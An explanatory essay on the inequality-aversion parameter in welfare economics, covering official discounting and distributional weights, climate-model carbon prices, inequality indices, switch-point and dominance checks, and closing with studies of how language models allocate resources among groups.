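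The original DICE model treats the world as a single consumer in each period, so its η does not measure aversion to inequality among people alive at the same time. Nordhaus's regional model, RICE, divides the world into regions but adds Negishi weights, which offset the higher value of money in poor regions. A dollar then counts the same in India as in the United States. In effect, Nordhaus used a value of 0 between rich and poor countries, so his work is not a precedent for using 2 in that comparison.

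In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency used an inequality-aversion parameter of 1.24 in its central estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. It fitted this value to a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent, and added up damage across the world without weighting it by income.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, gives a range of 1 to 3 for the inequality-aversion parameter. The range is for use in the discounting formula, so it mainly concerns inequality between generations. If consumption grows at 2 per cent a year, it adds between 2 and 6 percentage points to the discount rate. The range is a much weaker guide to redistribution than it looks, because when one person alive today has ten times as much as another, an extra unit of consumption for the poorer person could count for anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times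 as much as one for the richer person.

### Values inside indices

The United Nations Development Programme sets the inequality-aversion parameter at 1 in its inequality-adjusted Human Development Index. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, and reduces each according to how unequally it is distributed. The proportional reduction is the Atkinson index, which at this value equals one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean.

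The same value of 1 applies to income, schooling and length of life. It is a value of η for income, but is closer to γ for the other two, because there it expresses a judgement about how the goods should be shared and does not concern the value of money. The surveys of health and income give no reason to expect the same number for all three.

A geometric mean is zero if anyone has zero, and many adults have never been to school. The Programme's technical notes solve this by adding one year to everybody's schooling before measuring inequality. The choice of one year matters a good deal. For two people with 0 and 10 years of schooling, the Atkinson index depends on the addition as follows:

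| Years added | Levels used | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 and 10.1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 and 11 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2 and 12 | 0.30 |

For income, the Programme measures inequality in incomes themselves but applies the reduction to an index built from the logarithm of average income. A country with an average income of $20,000 and an Atkinson index of 0.2 has an equally distributed equivalent income of $16,000. On the Programme's scale, which runs from $100 to $75,000, the country's income index is 0.80, and the reduction lowers it to 0.64. A country with no inequality would get 0.64 with an average income of only about $6,900. The published index therefore penalises inequality far more heavily than a parameter of 1 would if it applied directly to income. The Programme discloses the procedure in its technical notes, but a reader who knows only that the parameter is 1 would not guess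 the procedure's effect.

The World Bank's prosperity gap has no explicit inequality-aversion parameter. It is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a standard of prosperity, which the Bank originally set at $25 a day. The factor is 5 for someone on $5 a day and 0.5 for someone on $50, so the gap for the two of them is 2.75.

Because each person contributes 25/income, minimising the prosperity gap is the same as maximising the sum of −1/income, which is the Atkinson total at η = 2. An extra dollar for the person on $5 reduces the gap 100 times as much as an extra dollar for the person on $50. The Bank's economists chose a measure that is easy to explain, and its formula implies η = 2. A government that adopted the prosperity gap as a target would accept steeper weights than those in either the British or the American guidance.

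Very low incomes strongly affect such a measure. Someone recorded as having 25 cents a day contributes 100, as much as 20 people on $5 a day. Incomes recorded that low often reflect mistakes or a bad week, so the Bank raises all lower figures to 25 cents before averaging. This floor affects the results just as a change in the parameter would.

The US Census Bureau publishes Atkinson indices of household income for parameters of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These parameters give a household with half of another's income between 1.2 and 1.7 times the other's weight. Publishing three values makes the choice of parameter visible and lets readers compare the results. All three are below 1, and below almost every value in official cost-benefit guidance. Values of 1 or more would not work for households that report no income, so the Bureau may have chosen lower values for that reason, rather than because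 its statisticians favour mild inequality aversion.

### What keeps a convention in place

| Convention | What it weights | Value | Meaning | Weight on someone with half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK discounting, February 2026 | Consumption in different years | 1 | ρ | 2 |
| UK distributional weights, February 2026 | Household income | 1.3 | ρ | 2.5 |
| Freeman and Groom's proposal | Both of these | 1.25 | ρ and η | 2.4 |
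| US circulars of 2023 | Income | 1.4 | ρ | 2.6 |
| US circular of 2003, in force again | Dollars, equally | 0 | no weighting | 1 |
| German Environment Agency | Consumption in different countries | 1 | ρ | 2 |
| Stern review | Consumption of different generations | 1 | η | 2 |
| Nordhaus | Consumption of different generations | 2, later 1.45 | η, fitted to markets | 4, later 2.7 |
| Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index | Length of life, schooling, income | 1 | γ for the first two, η for income | 2, before the logarithm |
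| World Bank prosperity gap | Income or consumption | 2 | η | 4 |
| US Census Bureau | Household income | 0.25 to 0.75 | η | 1.2 to 1.7 |

These numbers have stayed in use because changing them disrupts comparisons, not because the evidence for them is good. The British value stayed at 1.0 from 2003 to 2026, although the Treasury's own guidance included two higher estimates. The growth rate used with it in the formula was the average for 1949 to 1999, which Freeman and Groom call out of date. Departments calculate with printed tables of discount factors, and any change makes new appraisals hard to compare with old ones. In an index, a new parameter would likewise change countries' rankings for reasons unrelated to what happened in those countries.

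A convention is also more likely to last if it rarely affects decisions. The Treasury requires analysts to show unweighted results next to weighted ones, and tells officials not to choose projects by a single benefit-cost ratio. Freeman and Groom found that government analysts use the weights inconsistently, and recommend applying them routinely. If that happens, the choice of exponent will begin to affect how money is divided between regions, and ministers whose regions lose will have a reason to attack it. The American weights could have changed which regulations passed, and the next administration dropped them.

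If every department uses 1.3, a minister can compare a bus scheme with a flood defence without wondering whether each department chose the exponent that favoured its own project. Outsiders can also check the calculation, and anyone who uses a different value has to explain why. These advantages would be nearly as great with 1.2 or 1.5, so they are not evidence that 1.3 is right.

Agreement between governments on a value is weak evidence for it, because they rely on overlapping research. Groom co-wrote both the study behind the Treasury's estimate of 1.5 and the review that recommended 1.25. The British and American weights come from the literature on the marginal utility of income, so a flaw in its methods would affect both.

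The cost-benefit conventions also do not help in choosing γ. If an analyst measured a policy's effects in life satisfaction and applied the Treasury's value of 1.3, a point for a person at level 2 would count about seven times as much as a point for a person at level 9, whereas Layard and Oparina's respondents put the ratio at about two.

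## Checking whether the ranking depends on the value

Surveys, tax schedules and official guidance leave a wide range of possible values. An analyst does not have to narrow that range if the same option ranks first at every value within it.

Suppose a government can choose between three policies, and the population has three groups of equal size. The figures are annual incomes per person, in thousands of pounds.

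| Policy | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 100 | 150 |
| B | 16 | 40 | 76 | 132 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

If A is the present situation, B is a leaky transfer in which each person in the richest group gives up £24,000, each person in the poorest group receives £6,000, and the other 75 per cent is lost. C gives the poorest group another £4,000 each, but costs the middle group £10,000 and the richest group a further £26,000.

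The equally distributed equivalents put the three policies on one scale. Here γ stands for the parameter because the arithmetic is the same for any quantity. For incomes, the relevant evidence is about η.

| γ | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 33.3 | A |
| 1 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 31.1 | B |
| 2 | 22.2 | 29.8 | 29.0 | B |
| 3 | 16.7 | 25.3 | 27.3 | C |

### Finding the switch points

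A switch point is the value of γ at which two options change places in the ranking. The table shows that A and B change places between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, A leads by 42.2 to 40.3, and at 0.75, B leads by 38.4 to 38.1, so the switch point is between those two values. Halving the interval a few more times gives about 0.72. The same procedure puts the switch from B to C at about 2.2. A and C change places at 1.25, but this matters only if B is unavailable, because B beats both at that value.

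The tolerable-leak formula gives a quick estimate of the parameter value at which the ranking switches from A to B. For a 75 per cent leak and a tenfold income gap, the estimate is ln 4 / ln 10, or 0.60. The true value is higher because the formula assumes a small transfer.

The ranking of two options can reverse more than once as γ increases. For example, (10, 20, 60) ranks above (9.5, 30, 45) when γ is below about 0.7 and below it when γ is between about 0.7 and 3.1. When γ is higher still, (10, 20, 60) ranks first again because its lowest level is slightly higher. An analyst who tested only γ = 0 and γ = 4 would wrongly conclude that the choice of γ was irrelevant.

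A version of Descartes' rule of signs limits the number of possible switch points. It uses a list of both options' levels in ascending order, leaving out any levels they share. If both options cover the same number of people, the number of switch points is at most one less than the number of times the list changes from one option's levels to the other's. For A and B, the list is 10 (A), 16 (B), 76 (B), 100 (A), which changes twice, so there can be only one switch point. For B and C, the list changes four times, which allows up to three switch points, although only one is at a positive γ.

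Researchers often report results for a few round values instead. Del Campo and colleagues list climate studies that tried 0.5, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 2, and remark that modellers often pick such values ad hoc. With either set, A would rank first at one value and B at two, and readers would not see that C ranks first at some other values. Readers can use the switch points to find which policy to prefer at any value of γ.

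### Comparing the switch points with the evidence

For incomes, most estimates from national taxes lie between 1 and 2. B ranks first throughout that range, which includes the British Treasury's exponent of 1.3. A ranks first at the values inferred from foreign aid, roughly 0.4 to 0.7, and C ranks first at the median from the Finnish wage question, which is above 3. An official who thinks domestic taxes are the right precedent can therefore choose B without settling on a value between 1 and 2.

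If the same numbers measured well-being, different evidence would apply and the answer might change. Layard and Oparina's estimate of 0.48 favours A, while the 1.8 that fits Cooper and colleagues' corrected results favours B. Moving the zero point could also change the answer, even though it changes nobody's life. Raising it by 5 reduces the lowest levels to 5, 11 and 15, and moves the switch points from 0.72 and 2.2 to about 0.58 and 1.8. An evaluator with γ = 2 would then choose C instead of B.

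The analyst should also report how much could be lost if the chosen γ is wrong. At γ = 0, choosing B instead of A lowers the equally distributed equivalent by 12 per cent. At γ = 3, choosing B instead of C lowers it by 8 per cent, and this loss approaches 20 per cent as γ grows. By contrast, A can fall 50 per cent short of the best policy, and C can fall 33 per cent short. Someone who is very unsure about γ therefore has a reason to pick B, even without believing that the true value lies between B's switch points.

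### When every value agrees

There are no switch points between two options if one has generalised Lorenz dominance over the other. The check for this orders the people in each option from poorest to richest and adds up their levels one person at a time. One option dominates the other if its running total is at least as high at every step and higher at one or more.

| Policy | Poorest group | Poorest two groups | Everyone |
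|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 40, 100) | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| B (16, 40, 76) | 16 | 56 | 132 |
| C (20, 30, 50) | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| D (16, 40, 94) | 16 | 56 | 150 |

None of the first three policies dominates another. A has the largest sum, but its poorest group has less than the poorest group under B or C. Policy D makes the same transfer as B, but without the leak. It dominates both A and B, so it ranks above both at every positive γ, and the government can drop them if D is available. D does not dominate C, which ranks above it at γ = 3.

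To see why the check works, suppose we count each person's level only up to some cap. If one distribution dominates another, its capped sum is at least as large wherever the cap is. Any curve that rises and flattens is a mixture of such capped curves, so every priority-weighted total ranks the dominant distribution at least as high. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, gave the result for distributions with the same mean, where the check uses ordinary Lorenz curves, which plot the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) credit Anthony Shorrocks with extending it in 1983 to distributions with different totals.

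If one distribution dominates another, it ranks higher for every value of γ, and also under the Kolm-Pollak form and the rank weights behind the Gini index. Those rank weights fit many people's survey answers better than the Atkinson form does. Moving the zero point does not change the result, because it adds the same amount to both running totals at each step. If everyone's well-being depends on income through the same flattening curve, dominance in incomes also fixes the ranking for every value of ρ.

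The dominance check has two limits. First, a leaky transfer can never dominate the situation it starts from, because it lowers the sum, and only the sum counts at γ = 0. Such a transfer therefore always has a switch point. Second, the Atkinson ranking can be the same at every γ even without dominance. For example, (10, 20, 60) ranks above (9.9, 20.5, 40) at every γ, although its two poorest members have less between them. An analyst who finds no dominance should therefore calculate any switch points.

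### Countries that change places

Atkinson also compared income inequality across countries in 1970 and found that their order was highly sensitive to the parameter. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, made a similar comparison using Simon Kuznets's data for 12 countries around 1950. India and Sweden show most clearly how the order can change:

| Atkinson index | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
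|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.397 |
| Sweden | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.540 |

At γ = 0.5, Sweden is the sixth most equal of the 12 countries and India ties for tenth. At γ = 2, India is third and Sweden eleventh. Sweden's richest 5 per cent received 20 per cent of all income, against 34 per cent in India, but its poorest fifth received only 3.2 per cent, against 7.8 per cent in India. The ranking depends more on the gap at the top when γ is low and more on the gap at the bottom when γ is high. The two countries switch order at about γ = 0.9, so someone who uses 0.75 and someone who uses 1 would disagree about which is more equal.

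Such reversals were not rare. Schwartz and Winship found that the Lorenz curves crossed in 50 of the 66 pairs of countries, so the Lorenz check could settle only the other 16. Mexico, however, has the highest index at all three values.

These figures compare shares of income, not levels. If average income was at least 2.4 times as high in Sweden as in India, Sweden's poorest fifth had more income per person than India's, and Sweden dominates India in the generalised sense on these data. The actual ratio was much higher. The choice of γ therefore affects which country had the more equal distribution, but Sweden had the better distribution whichever value is chosen.

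### Carbon prices

In climate policy, the effect of the parameter depends on who suffers the damage. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two groups of equal size, with incomes of $4,000 and $40,000 a year. For one person from each group, climate damage of 5 per cent of their combined income comes to $2,200. The last three columns of the next table show the losses weighted so that a dollar lost by the richer person counts as 1.

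| How the loss is shared | Poorer person | Richer person | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $200 | $2,000 | 2,200 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| Equally | $1,100 | $1,100 | 2,200 | 12,100 | 111,100 |
| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 | $200 | 2,200 | 20,200 | 200,200 |

At η = 0 it makes no difference who loses. At η = 2 the weighted loss in the last row is nine times that in the first. (The weights apply to starting incomes, so they understate the harm to a person who loses half of everything.)

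Dennig and colleagues built this idea into RICE, Nordhaus's regional climate model, by dividing each of its 12 regions into five income groups. They kept Nordhaus's η of 2 and his pure time preference of 1.5 per cent throughout. When damage was proportional to income, the best carbon price was close to the undivided model's. When damage was inversely proportional to income, the best price was about as high as the undivided model's with Stern's lower η and time preference. Changing this factual assumption therefore made about as much difference as switching from Nordhaus's discounting parameters to Stern's.

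Redistribution, instead of a higher carbon price, could in principle protect the poor. When each income group in a region bore an equal share of the damage, the carbon price fell to the level in Nordhaus's version only with a flat 65 per cent tax on consumption, paid back in equal amounts within each region. That calculation generously assumes that the tax does not discourage anyone from working.

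Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues (2017), in *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes*, then varied η itself, using the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a time preference of 2 per cent. At η = 0 the best price for 2015 was $233 per tonne of carbon, or about $64 per tonne of carbon dioxide, however they distributed the damage. Above 0, even the direction of the effect depended on who gains and who pays:

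- If damage is proportional to income, or if rich and poor pay equal amounts towards cutting emissions, a higher η lowers the best price. People in the future will be richer on average, and the present poor need the money more.
- If damage falls mainly on the poor, or if the rich pay most of the cost of cutting emissions, a higher η raises the best price. The poor of the future then matter most.
- If time preference is zero, a higher η lowers the best price in every case they tried. The price is already so high that it prevents the worst damage, and the main concern becomes the burden on today's poor.

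With a time preference of 1 per cent, these effects roughly cancel out, and the carbon price hardly changes with η. This stability depends on the discount rate and on who bears the costs, so an analyst who tested only η in that version of the model might mistakenly call the price robust. When a result hardly moves, the analyst should vary η together with the assumptions that interact with it, to check whether two large effects are offsetting each other.

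The distribution of damage also mattered more than its total in many runs. Budolfson and colleagues tried damage functions in which 4 or 6 degrees of warming destroys half of global output. With η above 1, using these functions changed the best carbon price less than plausible changes in who bears the damage or pays for cutting emissions. *Risk, Inequality, and Climate Change* (Bernstein, Dennig and colleagues, 2022), which uses a later model, estimates that unequal damage adds $117 per ton to the best carbon tax.

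### The social cost of carbon with priority weights

Those models weight consumption. *Priority for the Worse Off and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Adler, Anthoff and colleagues, 2016) applies γ to well-being and keeps it separate from ρ. The social cost of carbon is the amount of present consumption whose loss would be as bad as the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Adler and colleagues calculate it in RICE for values of γ and ρ from 0 to 3, with a central value of 1 for both. Their central case sets the zero point at consumption of $500 a year, and they do not discount for time itself.

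The cost per ton depends heavily on whose consumption it is measured in. The prioritarian figures lie between $1,500 and $3,000 in 2015 dollars when measured in American consumption. They are much lower when measured in African consumption, or when the cost is spread across all regions in proportion to their consumption.

Whether raising γ increases or reduces the cost can also depend on whose present dollars we measure it in. Suppose climate change will take a dollar from someone who will live on $5,000 a year. The next table shows how many dollars each of two possible payers would have to lose today for the loss to be equally bad, with ρ = 1 and well-being set to zero at $500 a year.

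| γ | Payer with $50,000 a year | Payer with $2,500 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $0.50 |
| 1 | $20 | $0.35 |
| 2 | $40 | $0.24 |
| 3 | $80 | $0.17 |

A higher γ raises the cost for the first payer, who is richer than the victim, and lowers it for the second, who is poorer. The full model includes victims in many regions and periods, some richer than the payer and some poorer, so a higher γ gives more weight to some damages and less to others. Adler and colleagues report that γ makes little difference for the American yardstick when ρ is high. An analyst with this result could leave γ undecided for that calculation, but would still have to choose it for the African yardstick.

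They also found that a small amount of priority can partly replace time preference. If ρ, γ and time preference are all zero, the cost of carbon becomes extreme, because each ton harms many generations and nothing reduces the weight of their losses. Raising γ to slightly above 0.5 prevents this. At the central values, the prioritarian cost is higher than the discounted utilitarian one when ρ is above 0.5, but never more than five times as high. The zero point affected the cost less than either γ or ρ did.

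### Errors at the bottom of the scale

At high values of γ, the ranking depends most on the lowest recorded levels, which are often the least reliable. At γ = 2, someone wrongly recorded at 1 instead of 10 gets 100 times the weight they should. Raising their recorded level from 1 to 2 adds 1/1 − 1/2 = 0.5 to the total, while the true gain, from 10 to 11, adds about 0.009. A policy that gives one unit to this person therefore scores as well as a policy that gives one unit to each of 55 people correctly recorded at 10.

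A single bad record can also distort the result for a large population. Suppose that 1,000 people all have 40, but an error records one of them at 0.01. An analyst might correct for this by raising every recorded level below some floor to that floor. The table shows the equally distributed equivalent with and without this correction. The right answer is 40 in each case.

| γ | No correction | Floor at 1 | Floor at 4 |
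|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| 1 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 38.5 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 24.8 | 38.2 |

The error hardly matters up to γ = 1. At γ = 3 it outweighs the data on the other 999 people, and the result depends on the floor even after a correction. A high γ therefore requires better data on the poorest people than a value below 1.

Zeros are the extreme case. The formula cannot handle them when γ is 1 or more, and software may return an error or silently drop the record. Zero income does not always mean extreme poverty. It may belong to a student with support from parents, or to a business owner who made a loss in an otherwise good decade. Analysts have several remedies, each with a drawback:

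- Dropping the zeros leaves out people who may be the worst off. A policy that pushed somebody down to zero could then improve the score, because that person would disappear from the calculation.
- Replacing low levels with a floor, as the World Bank does at 25 cents a day, limits the damage from errors. But it also gives no credit for raising somebody from one level below the floor to another, which defeats the purpose of giving priority to the worst off.
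- Adding a constant to everyone's level, as the United Nations does for schooling, preserves credit for every gain. In effect it lowers the zero point, so the same γ gives less priority to the worst off.
- Using consumption, or income averaged over several years, often removes the zeros for a good reason, because people who had one bad year no longer look destitute.
- Using group averages, such as those for fifths of the population, makes single errors harmless but hides the poorest individuals in each group.

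The last remedy explains why the country comparisons based on Kuznets's data give reasonable results at γ = 2. Regional averages have the same effect in climate models. Adler and colleagues require the zero point to lie below the lowest average consumption in any region and period, so nobody in the model reaches it. Some real people in those regions may still consume less than the zero point.

Where possible, analysts should improve the measurements before resorting to a mechanical correction. If they must use a floor or a constant, repeating the calculation with a second one will show whether the ranking depends on the correction. If the switch points move a lot, part of the apparent disagreement about γ is about how to handle bad data.

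### A small set of policies for every value

An analyst can do all the calculations for three policies by hand, but a computer system that plans a sequence of decisions may have millions of possible policies, and a small change in γ can lead it to a very different one. Kim and colleagues study a system that affects several groups and tries to collect a separate reward for each. They compute a portfolio of policies instead of choosing γ in advance. A portfolio is a small set that contains a nearly best policy for every γ from 0 upwards, meaning one that reaches at least a chosen fraction a of the highest possible equally distributed equivalent at that γ.

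The algorithm starts at a high γ and works down towards 0. The starting value is

γ₀ = 1 + ln(number of groups) / ln(1/a)

Once the inequality-aversion parameter is high enough, the equally distributed equivalent is so close to the worst-off group's level that one policy can achieve at least a fraction a of the best possible equivalent at every value from there up to maximin. For three groups and a = 0.8, this range starts at about 5.9.

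The algorithm finds the best policy at γ₀, then looks for a lower γ down to which this policy still meets the target. A policy's equivalent never falls when γ falls, so if the policy's score at the current γ is at least a times the best possible score at some lower γ, it meets the target at every value in between. The search tests γ = 0 first, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval until it finds a value that passes. It computes a new best policy at that value and starts again.

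For policies A, B and C, with a = 0.8, the algorithm stops at five values, each half the one before:

| γ | Best policy | Its equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5.92 | C | 24.3 |
| 2.96 | C | 27.4 |
| 1.48 | B | 33.1 |
| 0.74 | B | 38.5 |
| 0.37 | A | 44.3 |

At γ = 0.37, A's 44.3 is more than 80 per cent of the 50 possible at γ = 0, so the search ends. The portfolio contains all three policies, even though B alone never falls below 80 per cent of the best. The algorithm guarantees that the set is good enough, but not that it is the smallest possible.

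The portfolio cannot grow very large, however. Every step except the last raises the best possible equivalent by a factor of at least 1/√a. If no reward is more than κ times another, the equivalent cannot rise by more than a factor of κ in total. The number of policies is therefore at most roughly

2 × ln κ / ln(1/a)

In the example, κ is 10, which gives a limit of about 21. For a = 0.9 and κ = 100, the limit is about 87. The number of groups affects where the search starts but not this limit.

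Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a simulated natural disaster. The second uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to pregnant women and mothers and must choose whom its health workers phone each week. In the third, a simulated taxi chooses between passengers on four routes, some of which are harder to serve. For each portfolio, the table gives the lowest fraction of the best score it reached over the values of γ they checked.

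| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 92% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Largest portfolio | 100% (5 policies) | 100% (7) | 99% (10) |

For the health calls, a single policy was nearly good enough for every γ, so arguing about the parameter would have achieved little. For disaster aid, adding a second policy made a big difference. Sets of randomly chosen policies did much worse, and five such policies reached only 63 per cent for disaster aid.

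The method can require a lot of computing because each new γ requires solving the planning problem again. The seven-policy portfolio for health calls took 69 such runs. Kim and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computing and has a fixed number of runs. It tries one high γ, then 0, then repeatedly splits the interval where the existing policies seem weakest. With seven runs, it reached 99 per cent on the same problem, though without a guarantee.

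All three tests compared only a finite list of policies trained beforehand, so "best" means the best on that list. The proof requires every reward to be positive, but the taxi gets zero reward for moving and a penalty for stopping in the wrong place. The taxi's eight-policy portfolio reached 87 per cent against a target of 90, and Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to randomness in training. κ compares the highest reward with the lowest, so a reward close to zero makes the limit on portfolio size useless, for the same reason that tiny incomes distort the Atkinson formula.

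A good score for the whole population can also hide large differences between policies for particular groups. B scores within 20 per cent of the best policy at every γ, but the poorest group gets £16,000 under B and £20,000 under C. Whoever picks from a portfolio needs to see what each group would receive under each policy, as well as the fraction of the best score that the policy achieves.

### What a sensitivity report should contain

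The levels that go into the formula are themselves estimates, and small errors in them can matter as much as γ. If B raised the poorest group's income to only £14,000 instead of £16,000, it would rank first only for values between 0.9 and 1.7, about half of its former range. A sensitivity report should therefore test the forecasts along with the parameter. For the three policies, it might look like this:

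| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity weighted | Annual income per person, in thousands of pounds, with zero at no income |
| Effects on each group | (10, 40, 100), (16, 40, 76) and (20, 30, 50) |
| Dominance | No policy dominates another |
| Switch points | A to B at 0.72, B to C at 2.2 |
| Evidence on η | Mostly 1 to 2 from national taxes, below 1 from foreign aid, above 3 from some survey questions |
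| Loss from choosing B at other values | 12% at 0, 8% at 3, at most 20% |
| Treatment of low levels | None needed for group averages; individual records not tested |
| Most important forecast | The poorest group's income under B; £2,000 less would make C the best policy at η = 2 |

The report should not treat the share of the range over which an option wins as the probability that it is the right choice, because that share depends on how the analyst expresses the parameter. B wins over half of the range from 0 to 3. If the analyst instead expresses the parameter as the weight on someone with a tenth as much income, the same range runs from 1 to 1,000, and B wins only between about 5 and 164, or 16 per cent of it.

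## Who should choose the value for an AI system

A sensitivity report shows an official where the ranking changes, but a computer system that allocates resources every week must be given a specific value for the parameter. Suppose a charity uses such a system to divide its health workers between a town and a group of remote villages. The town has as many pregnant women as the villages combined. Without visits, 60 per cent of the women in the town and 20 per cent of those in the villages complete their course of check-ups. Sending every worker to the town would raise its rate to 80 per cent. Sending them all to the villages would raise the rate there only to 30 per cent, because the workers would spend much of the day travelling. If the charity splits the workers, the rate in each place rises in proportion to the share of workers sent there.

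An hour of a health worker's time raises the completion rate twice as much in the town as in the villages, so the villages get visits only if their weight is at least twice the town's. If all the visits go to the town, the rates are 80 in the town and 20 in the villages, and the villages' relative weight is 4^γ, which reaches 2 at γ = 0.5. If all the visits go to the villages, the rates are 60 and 30, and the relative weight is 2^γ, which is at least 2 when γ is 1 or more. When γ is between 0.5 and 1, the best plan splits the visits.

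| γ | Share of visits to the villages | Completion rate in the town | Completion rate in the villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 74% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 67% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 62% | 29% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 60% | 30% |

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, has to ration its health workers' phone calls. Kim and colleagues note that its staff may want to give priority to older or poorer mothers.

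If nobody chooses γ and the programmers tell the system to maximise completed courses, it uses γ = 0 and the villages get no visits. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) shows that even an algorithm with no explicit welfare goal, which only minimises its prediction errors, makes the same decisions as one that maximises welfare under some set of weights. Nobody chose those weights, and they may be harder to defend than equal ones.

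### Leaving it to the model

The easiest option is to describe the situation to a language model and let it allocate the visits. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness, and they can answer immediately in cases that no survey covers. But to choose the value, a model would need to be reasonably consistent in how much priority it gives the worse off.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Each model assigned questions one at a time to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Giving most of the questions to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers for the money than spreading them evenly. The benchmark measures equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient got, and output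 as correct answers relative to cost. The overall score multiplies the two.

| Allocator | Equality | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 at high reasoning effort (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Simple rule: whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
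| Simple rule: one of those with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models put output ahead of equality. The last two rows make it hard to accept that this describes the models' values. Both simple rules outscored every model, and no model achieved much more than half the output of the rule that pursued output. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-questions rule on both equality and output. The models produced considerable inequality with little gain in output, partly because some of them gave more weight to the recipients' initial ratings than to their actual results. An allocator that misjudges recipients' ability can look indifferent to inequality simply because it is bad at the task. The scores also can't be converted into a γ for people, because the recipients were programs, which don't benefit from questions.

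The benchmark gives stronger evidence that the models' behaviour is easy to change. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for high inequality raised the average score of ten models by 0.08, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 0.23, but usually lowered output.

A model's answer can also depend on whether it proposes a division or chooses one from a list. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten problems about dividing goods and sometimes money, taken from an earlier study of people. People often picked the division that left everyone about equally well off. The models rarely proposed that division, but GPT-4o and Claude consistently chose it when given a list of divisions.

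Neither answer reveals a γ, because a preference for equal outcomes is different from priority for the worse off. In an example that Hosseini and Khanna use to explain the problems, two people can end up with 35 each, 80 and 40, or 45 and 65. Every priority-weighted total is higher for 80 and 40 than for 35 each, since both people gain. An evaluator with a γ above about 2.1 would choose 45 and 65.

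Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tried to measure a model's inequality-aversion parameter. They repeatedly asked the model to choose between two outcomes and used each answer to narrow the range of values that could explain its choices. This took about ten questions on average and never more than 25. The outcomes were harms to groups, for instance after a disaster, so a higher p means more aversion to inequality, whereas for welfare a lower p does. At p = 1 only the sum of the harms matters, and as p approaches infinity only the worst-hit group matters. The conversion γ = 1 − p therefore does not apply. For example, if one option harms two groups by 10 and 40 and another harms each by 30, an evaluator with p = 2 picks the first option and one with p = 3 picks the second.

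Becquey and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, running the search 100 times from each end of the range. In the disaster scenario, the results for all four models were close to the plain sum when the search started at p = 1, but tended to be more egalitarian when it started at infinity. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models' answers followed whatever the first questions seemed to favour, and suggest asking some random questions first to prevent this. Until someone shows that this works, a developer could get a low or a high value from the same model by choosing where to start the search.

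Newer tests have not found models' views to be more consistent. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 208 medical cases that each offered two defensible actions. When one action served justice, the models chose it between 57 and 70 per cent of the time, and they favoured equal distribution over the needs of the sickest. However, Zhao and colleagues' definition of equality includes doubts about spending $2 million a year on one patient, which an evaluator with γ = 0 would share, so this result may be less opposed to the benchmark's than it looks.

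In the same study, the models' choices depended far more on who was deciding in the case than on which model was answering. Among the GPT models, the odds of putting the patient's own wishes first were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. Some of that difference may come from the dilemmas themselves, since committees and individuals appeared in different cases. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) similarly reports that the setting in which a model is deployed shifts its preferences far more than rewording the question does.

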